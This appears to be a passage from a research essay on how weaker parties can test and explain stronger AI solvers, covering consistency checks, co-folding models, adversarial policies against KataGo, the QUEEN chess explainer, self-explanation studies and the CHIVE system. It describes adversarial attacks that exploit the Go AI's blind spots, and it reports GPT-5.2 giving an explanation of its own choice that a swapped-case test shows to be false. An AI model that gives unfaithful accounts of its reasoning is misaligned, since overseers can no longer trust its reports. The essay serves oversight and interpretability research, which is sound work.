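| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

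Bayes' rule requires that the chance of B times the chance of A given B equal the chance of A times the chance of B given A. GPT-4 improved least on this rule, which Fluri and colleagues take as a sign that complex checks will keep finding errors as models improve. However, the score for this rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2. For the first two rules, the probabilities themselves have to be off by 0.2. The high failure rate may therefore partly reflect a stricter test.

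Fixing one kind of inconsistency did not fix the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Both models are now old and their failure rates are out of date, but the result is still a reason not to infer general consistency from one successful check.

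For legal judgments, they asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 people in the COMPAS data, then changed only each person's criminal record, making it better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5 denied bail for the original record but granted it for a worse one. These decisions are clearly inconsistent, even to someone who doesn't know the right bail decision.

They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction. But when they used the model's internals to find the fact it weighted most and reworded that one, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. The internals helped them choose which fact to reword, although the failure was still visible in the outputs.

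### Changing a protein so that a drug should no longer fit

Biologists face a similar problem with programs that predict how molecules fit together. A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and many drugs work by settling into a pocket in a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs take the protein's sequence of residues and a description of the smaller molecule, called a ligand, and predict the position of every atom. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report that AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands in a standard test within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier program.

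Masters and colleagues tested whether such programs have learned the physical forces that hold a ligand in place. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds the ligand ATP. Positively charged residues in the enzyme's binding pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail. The researchers made three altered versions, each replacing all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. The first used glycine, which has almost no side chain, and so removed most of the interactions that hold ATP. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The third used residues as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity.

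With glycine, all four programs still put ATP in its usual place. With phenylalanine, two left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Masters and colleagues then made the same kinds of change to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among those with confidence scores above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of the ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still placed 42% to 52% in the original position. The researchers conclude that the programs rely on patterns in the whole sequence rather than on the physics of binding.

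This conclusion assumes that the ligand would really leave the altered pocket. To check, Masters and colleagues simulated the motion of the atoms and measured how often the ligand stayed bound:

| Simulated system | Share of the time bound |
| --- | --- |
| ATP, original CDK2 | 61% |
| ATP, pocket changed to glycine | 42% |
| ATP, pocket filled with phenylalanine | 0% |
| ATP, pocket changed to dissimilar residues | 0% |
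| Glucose in another enzyme, unaltered | 91% |
| Glucose with one added methyl group | 81% |
| Glucose with two added methyl groups | 6% |

The glycine test is poor evidence against the programs because ATP still binds to the altered pocket much of the time. Masters and colleagues explain that ATP keeps its contacts with the protein's backbone and that nothing blocks it from entering the pocket. The other two changes are much better tests.

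The glucose results also show that intuition can be wrong. After one methyl group was added, the program Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket, while the other three programs hardly moved it. The other three were probably closer to the truth, because the molecule stayed bound 81% of the time in simulations by Masters and colleagues, even though they describe Chai-1's response as the expected one. With two methyl groups, the glucose should have left the pocket.

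The simulations are also approximate, and they are used in place of laboratory measurements of the altered proteins. A weaker party can refute a stronger one only if it knows what should happen after the change. It can work this out from the rules of chess when a board is mirrored, but it needs another model to predict the effect of altering a protein, and that model may have errors of its own.

The wording of the query also matters. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, note that structure predictors often learn only from molecules that do bind. The predictors' confidence scores therefore rate a predicted position on the assumption that the molecule binds. If ATP doesn't bind at all, asking such a program where it binds has no correct answer, and the old pocket may be the least bad one available. This could explain some of the predicted positions,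 but not the overlapping atoms.

### What the unchanged prediction depends on

Even a clear failure doesn't show what the program used to make its prediction. Besides the sequence, most of the programs receive an alignment, which lists related proteins from a database, and sometimes the known structures of similar proteins. Masters and colleagues think a database search would very probably return the same relatives after the pocket had changed, so much of the input would stay the same.

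This may be another case of overdetermination. If the pocket residues and the alignment both indicate the same position, changing only the residues may not change the prediction, so an unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the program always ignores the residues. A more informative experiment would alter the pocket with and without the alignment and compare the results.

Memorizing one complex cannot fully explain the failures. CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, but Masters and colleagues also tested a complex of the protein MEK1 that was not. Three of the four programs predicted its structure well, and those three kept the ligand in nearly the same position after every change to the pocket. The fourth misplaced the ligand even in the original complex.

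Researchers have also run the opposite test, making changes that should not matter. In *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023), Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues altered five residues in each of 111 proteins related to COVID-19, limiting how unusual the replacements could be. They sampled altered sequences at random and kept the one whose predicted structure differed most from the original prediction. The similarity between the two predictions averaged about 34%, where 100% means identical.

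Alkhouri and colleagues' test of AlphaFold assumes that proteins with very similar sequences fold alike. This is usually true, but they acknowledge exceptions in which a small change in sequence alters the whole fold. Choosing the most extreme result makes the assumption less safe, because a search for large changes in the prediction would also find any real exceptions that AlphaFold had predicted correctly.

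### Learned physics and memory in the same program

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) tests a more detailed prediction. Proteins move between several shapes, and physics determines how much time they spend in each. A program that had fully learned the physics should therefore generate each shape about as often as it occurs.

Hasyim studied Boltz-2, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a structure appears. Different noise can produce a different structure, but a structure with a probability of one in 100,000 would take about 100,000 runs to find. Hasyim's method keeps the early part of a run, modifies the noise in the rest, and then accepts or rejects the new structure by a rule that favours rare ones. A statistical correction removes the effect of this rule and gives the probability that Boltz-2 would produce each structure in ordinary use. The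 method requires control over the noise at every step, which someone who can only submit a sequence would not have.

Boltz-2 often predicted the main shape correctly but gave it a badly wrong probability. It gave chignolin, a ten-residue protein, a 0.0025% chance of being unfolded, while the experimental value is about 45%. Experiments show that the bacterial protein EF-Tu has an open shape when bound to the molecule GDP, but Boltz-2 gave a shape close to it a probability of only 0.0009%.

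Other results look more like learned physics. The protein p38α has two pockets that can hold the same drug-like molecule. Given that molecule alone, Boltz-2 put it in the first pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added another molecule that occupies the first pocket, Boltz-2 put the original one in the second pocket 99.99% of the time. This is the right response, although Boltz-2 had seen similar arrangements in training.

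The best evidence against pure memorization is a half-open shape of EF-Tu with no counterpart in the training data. Hasyim checked this shape with two physical models. One found an energy minimum there, which suggests that the shape could be real, but the other found no clear minimum. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics but is biased towards structures near its training data. The pocket tests are consistent with this conclusion, so they are better evidence that the programs have incomplete knowledge of physics than that the programs have none.

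### The Go opponent that amateurs can beat

A party that is weak at a task may need many queries to find a stronger solver's failures. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained neural networks to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The networks they trained started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with weaker versions. When searching for a move, the networks used KataGo's network to predict its replies, so training took a very large number of queries.

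The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the opponent took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing completely stopped this attack.

Wang and colleagues then trained another opponent against the protected version. This took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of KataGo's training effort. The new opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of games against an unprotected KataGo that used 4,096 search steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. Even with ten million steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

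Both opponents lose to human amateurs. They learned which positions lead KataGo into mistakes, not how to find better moves in general. This is strong evidence that a party can learn where a solver fails without matching its ability, but the training took six processor-years, so it is a poor example of questioning that takes little compute.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned to exploit the failure by studying the opponent's games. Without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time, and he could win even after giving it a nine-stone head start. His approach worked against other Go programs too, while the trained opponent won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. He had recognized a general weakness, and "KataGo misjudges large rings of stones" is a behavioural explanation that is useful for predicting new games.

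KataGo misjudges positions in which stones form a ring. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before its stones were captured. To investigate why, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity in KataGo's network was similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the activity in those same places. These results suggest where in the network the mistake arises, but not what calculation goes wrong.

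Attempts to repair KataGo also suggest that the behavioural explanation is incomplete. Its developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and the original attack almost stopped working. After another 1,155 processor-days of training, the opponent won 47% of games against the repaired version at 4,096 search steps. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new ring attack won 65% of games against a version of KataGo from December 2023. The developers added positions from that attack to the training data, but another ring attack won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.

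The later attacks used rings with different shapes inside them. These differences hardly affect the best play, and people handle all of them easily. A person who has learned the general idea can therefore recognize new cases that KataGo still gets wrong after training on old ones. This shows that knowing how to trigger a mistake is not enough to predict which changes to the solver will remove it. A better explanation might not lead to a repair either, since a well-understood flaw may still be hard to train away.

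## Explainers that share the solver's internals or its strength

If a faithful explanation has to reproduce the solver's reasoning, an explainer should do better when it can see the solver's internals or is as good at the task as the solver. Several experiments from 2026 give explainers one or both of these advantages. In most of them, the explainer has to predict what the solver would do without running it, so the results are limited evidence about explainers that can ask questions.

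### A language model connected to a chess network

QUEEN, a system that Bhaskar and colleagues described in October 2026, shares both the solver's internals and its strength. It connects SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, to the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, which plays at a nearly superhuman level even without searching ahead. Leela's network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists at each layer. QUEEN's added connections let the language model use the lists from every layer while it writes.

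Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connections on questions whose answers a program could check. The early questions were about which pieces stood on a file or which moves were legal. Later ones covered the same things after as many as eight further moves, and the model answered 96% of the hardest kind correctly. It then learned what an explanation should contain (a recommended move, the expected line of play and the reasons) from about 8,400 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rating was then 1782 Elo, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

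The model then went through seven rounds of further training. Each round started from about 400,000 positions and had five steps:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three to be mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model explains the three positions that these moves lead to.
3. If any of these explanations recommends a mistake, the procedure drops the original position and starts again from the one where the mistake occurred.
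4. Otherwise, another language model merges the three explanations into one explanation of the original position, with instructions not to add anything new.
5. A program compares the merged explanation's line of play with the model's original line at the first move where they differ. It keeps the merged explanation only if Stockfish prefers its move, and the model trains on the explanations that remain.

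This resembles the way AlphaZero learned, by searching ahead and then training the network to reach the same conclusions without the search. QUEEN's rating after each round was 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each model played only 32 games for its rating, so the drop in the fifth round may be due to chance, but the total gain of 915 points is far too large to be. The ratings use the scale of the online chess site Lichess, on which the median grandmaster is rated 2730.

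### Strong play and weaker descriptions

Bhaskar and colleagues argue that an explanation can only be as good as the move it explains, so a system must play well to give useful explanations. This applies to a system that recommends its own moves, because persuasive reasons for a blunder would do harm.

They score explanations on accuracy, substantiation and coherence. Accuracy is the system's playing strength. Substantiation is the share of its expected lines without a mistake, defined as a move that lowers the expected win rate by 10% or more. For coherence, GPT-5.6 Sol rates the text from 1 to 5 on several points, including whether it considers the right alternatives and uses chess concepts correctly.

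| System | Elo | Lines without a mistake, ordinary positions | Choice of alternatives | Use of concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QUEEN | 2697 | 66.6% | 3.51 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 63.0% | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 61.5% | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 47.1% | 2.82 | 2.94 |

QUEEN is by far the strongest player in the table but has the lowest score for concepts, below even Luna, which is almost 900 points weaker. The score covers false claims about the board and about the purpose of each move, so it reflects accuracy as well as style. Bhaskar and colleagues think the training loop is responsible, because merging explanations can't teach the model concepts it has never seen and can pass on concepts it has invented. QUEEN is also a much smaller language model than its rivals, and one of those rivals was the judge. The table therefore can't establish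 how playing strength affects explanations, but it shows that a system can play much better than its competitors and still describe the game less accurately.

None of the three scores compares an explanation with what happens inside the network. An early version of QUEEN avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, but in only 9.7% once Leela was removed, so the system clearly uses the information in Leela's layers. That doesn't show that its text describes Leela's reasoning. On 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose Leela's preferred move only 46.2% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues present this as evidence that QUEEN isn't copying Leela's move and inventing a reason afterwards. It also means that on more than half of these positions, QUEEN was justifying a move Leela would not have played.

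QUEEN's text could still be faithful to its own reasoning, because it writes its reasons before it names its final move, and they may influence the choice. One could test this by changing a sentence partway through, such as the verdict on a sacrifice, and checking whether the recommended move changes. The training loop doesn't reward this connection, though. It keeps an explanation if Stockfish rates its line of play highly, even if the stated reasons had nothing to do with how the model found that line.

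A test of strength alone requires copies of an explainer that differ in skill. The successive versions of QUEEN could serve as these copies, because their ratings differ by up to 915 points while their access to Leela stays the same. Even this test would not isolate strength completely, because later versions have also had more practice at writing explanations.

### Training models to explain their own features

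Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They kept one language model fixed as the solver and trained several explainers on the same facts about it. They then tested what they call the "privileged access hypothesis", that a copy of the solver should make the best explainer.

One task was to describe features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that respond to a particular kind of input. If a feature becomes active at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The explainer received the feature itself in place of a word and wrote a description. Most of the training data came from an existing collection of features that another language model had described.

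The solver was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For one column of the table, a language model compared each description with the one in the collection. For the other two, a model used the description to predict where in a text the pattern would be active, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. These two columns cover kinds of pattern that the explainers had not trained on: the network's whole activity at one word, and the difference in activity between two similar texts.

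| Explainer | Match with existing description | Whole activity | Difference in activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the solver) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activity matched first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

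The 70-billion-parameter model is far more capable than the solver but was worse at explaining it. On whole activity, both this model and Qwen3 did worse than a simple lookup that repeated the description of the most similar feature in the training data.

### Shared reasoning or matching representations

The copy of the solver may have done well because it reasons in the same way as the solver, or only because it uses the same internal code. Results in the table favour the second explanation. Llama 3 is a different model but did as well as the copy. It has the same design as the solver and similar training, and its activity at the same place in the same text is about 97% similar to the solver's.

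The larger Llama supplies better evidence. Its internal activity has twice as many numbers as the solver's, so Li and colleagues had to add a translation between the two. The large model scored 12.6 on whole activity when the translation started out random, and 33.8 when they first trained the translation to turn the solver's activity into something close to the large model's own activity on the same text. This training changed how the explainer received the solver's activity without making the two models reason more alike beforehand. The translation was still rough, which may account for the rest of the gap.

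The copy of the solver also learned faster than Qwen3. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy had already reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen3 had reached between 24% and 66%. Qwen3 presumably needed more training to learn to read the solver's activity.

However, sharing the solver's internals does not by itself make a model the best explainer. When Li and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 as the solver, a copy scored 43.5 for matching the existing descriptions, while a version that Google had also trained to follow instructions scored 57.1. The extra training made the explainer slightly less similar to the solver but better at describing the solver's features, so explaining required a separate skill that the solver did not automatically have.

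The scores also depend on the quality of the descriptions in the collection. A person checked 100 answers that had received a score of zero and blamed a vague or wrong description for 43.5% of them. Fewer than 30% were clear mistakes by the explainer.

### Changing the solver's internal activity

Another of their tasks used activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's internal activity with activity from a different run. For example, they might record the model's activity at "Rome" in "Rome is the capital of", then insert it at "Paris" when the model runs on "Paris is the capital of". If the answer changes from France to Italy, the inserted activity carried information that the answer depends on.

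Patching is a counterfactual query about the solver's internals. It gives a component the value it would have had on another input, whereas ablation removes the component. Patching can therefore test claims about the solver's steps that can't be tested by changing the input. Someone who doesn't know which country Paris is in could patch a network that answers that question and read the result, so the method requires access to the network but not skill at its task.

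Li and colleagues trained their explainers to predict, without running the patch, whether it would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. A copy of Qwen3 got both parts right for 64.0% of patches to Qwen3, compared with 54.1% for an explainer built from Llama. When Llama was the solver, a copy of Llama got 48.6% and the explainer built from Qwen3 got 41.7%.

Most of the copies' advantage must have come from something other than a better ability to read the inserted activity. When Li and colleagues trained them without showing them that activity, the copies still scored 59.9% and 45.2%, which is better than the other model did when it could see the activity. The copies may have been good at predicting what a model like themselves would answer when given that text.

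### Predicting the answer without a hint

This possibility matters even more for input ablation. Li and colleagues gave the solver multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer saw the question and hint as ordinary text, without the solver's internal activity, and had to predict how the solver's answer would change if the hint were removed.

| Solver | Copy of the solver | Other model | Solver without training as an explainer |
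| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The copies were better by 25 percentage points for Qwen3 and 7 for Llama. But a copy of the solver can do this task simply by answering the question as if the hint were not there. It would then be right because it produces the same answers as the solver, which requires no information about how it reaches them.

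An outsider that is allowed to question the solver can do something even easier, which is to delete the hint and ask again. Li and colleagues define the correct result as the solver's most likely answer without the hint, so this one query gives the correct result. The copy's 25-point advantage is over an outsider that is not allowed to question the solver.

The last column of the table shows that a model can carry out every step that led to its answers and still fail to explain them. Without extra training, Qwen3 gave a fully correct account of the hint's effect on its own answers only 8.9% of the time. Removing the hint changed about half of its answers, but it predicted a change in just 8.6% of cases. When an answer did change, it named the new one correctly 10.3% of the time.

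This is a problem for anyone who asks a model, "What would have made you answer differently?" A useful reply has to name a change that would alter the answer. Qwen3 could seldom recognize such a change even when somebody pointed to it, so there is little reason to trust it to think of one. The same model improved to 83.4% after training on examples made from real ablations, so the facts it needed came from someone running the altered questions.

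### Self-explanations and explanations from stronger models

Models give useful explanations of their own answers in some settings, even without special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Another model, the predictor, then tried to guess the first model's answer about a similar case that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation.

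If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The score measures behavioural faithfulness as the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 33%, because the explanation added 10 of the 30 missing percentage points. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

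Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have special information about themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Explanation from another family | Share of the benefit that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
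| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations were better than those from outside models in every family. Mayne and colleagues report that this held even when the outside model was stronger, which matches the result of the feature experiments. The advantage was small, though, as an explanation from a model of another family kept about nine-tenths of the benefit.

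Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment does not establish this, because the outside models never questioned the model being predicted and had no chance to learn from its inputs and outputs. Each outside model explained its own answer to the original question, and its only connection to the predicted model was that both gave the same answer.

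Mayne and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal predictor would score if it knew each model's most common answer to every altered question. It would score 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for the models' own explanations. No predictor can always be right, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An outsider could approach the ideal predictor's scores by asking the model each altered question several times.

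This comparison is not entirely fair to explanations, since people want them partly to avoid running every case. A fair test would let an outsider question the model about some cases and write an explanation, then compare it with the model's own explanation on cases neither explainer had seen. BinProp's chess motifs are tested in a similar way, but without a self-explaining engine for comparison.

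Self-explanations can also be badly wrong. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would avoid taking action. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again killing the men. An outsider with no view on the dilemma could have shown that the explanation was false with that one query.

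The wider evidence on privileged access is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes experiments in which models sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into their internal activity. It also cites a study in which models estimated the randomness setting used for their own text no better than that used for other models' text. In another study, explainers passed standard tests of describing a model's internal activity without access to that activity. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

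### Explaining a model by editing its prompts

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that explains language models by asking counterfactual questions. CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of many thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

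In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short program with this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With 10 and 2 as inputs, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by describing it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. It also made the error with other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", but rarely with neutral names. The investigator concluded that Gemma was relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

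That conclusion is an explanation of Gemma's behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues explicitly do not present it as an account of the model's internal computation. They also warn that many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They treat the measured effect of each edit as established. With thirty responses, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect large effects. For their later tests, they count an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if the change was 15 points or less.

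CHIVE is good evidence that a model can find out what another model's answers depend on by running a modest number of well-chosen queries. But Opus 4.6 is much more capable than Gemma 3, so CHIVE is not evidence about weaker explainers. The behaviour looked worth investigating because Opus could detect that Gemma had the range wrong, and a weaker explainer might have missed the error. But if asked why Gemma said "2 to 9", a weaker explainer could still have renamed the inputs and counted the responses without being able to work out the range.

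The investigator's strength affects which ideas it tests, but not whether a measured result is true, because the result comes from the solver's responses. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper model, Qwen3.5, also carried out successful investigations, at less than a tenth of the usual $1 to $2 each. They expect stronger investigators to find more interesting behaviours and explore more possible causes.

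### Reading the internals without running the experiment

Karvonen and colleagues then used CHIVE's results to test whether seeing a model's internals helps to predict its behaviour. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim such as "Renaming the inputs would change whether the model gets the range wrong." It had to estimate the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's internal activity:

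- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder turns the activity at a chosen word into a written description.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into features, each with a short label.

None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, with a second model as the target, and after an AI agent spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

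The tools supplied some relevant information. For the misread function, Karvonen and colleagues report that the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In other cases the tools left out what mattered or pointed to the wrong cause. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt being tested and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

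As with the journalists' model of COMPAS scores, the evidence usually showed that two things were correlated, not that one depended on the other. The predictors could not run experiments to test for dependence. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out editing the prompt because it would have revealed the answer, and activation patching because it could have come close to doing so. Their study therefore compares predictions made with and without access to the solver's internals, in both cases without intervening. It counts against the idea that seeing the solver's internal activity is enough to explain its behaviour, but it does not show that internal access is useless to an explainer that can also run experiments.

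Karvonen and colleagues point out two further limits. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd turn in a story, and more complicated behaviour may leave clearer traces in a network. People also use these tools to find out what a model believed, for example whether it knew it was hiding something. There may be no edit that settles such a question, as with the doctored camera in the vault. Even so, they recommend treating causal claims that rest on these tools as only suggestive.

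Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they used the results of CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. Two Qwen models learned to judge whether a given edit would change what they had done, and improved substantially on behaviours not in the training data. They also got better at recognizing when a hint had determined their answer, although none of the training examples involved hints. This is encouraging because earlier training methods had not carried over well. The paper cites one that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 on a more general set.

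Training the models to write full explanations of their own behaviour gave weaker and less consistent results. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that either kind of training taught the models to inspect their own reasoning. The models may have learned from the experiments which kinds of edit tend to matter, and an outside explainer could learn that from the same experiments.
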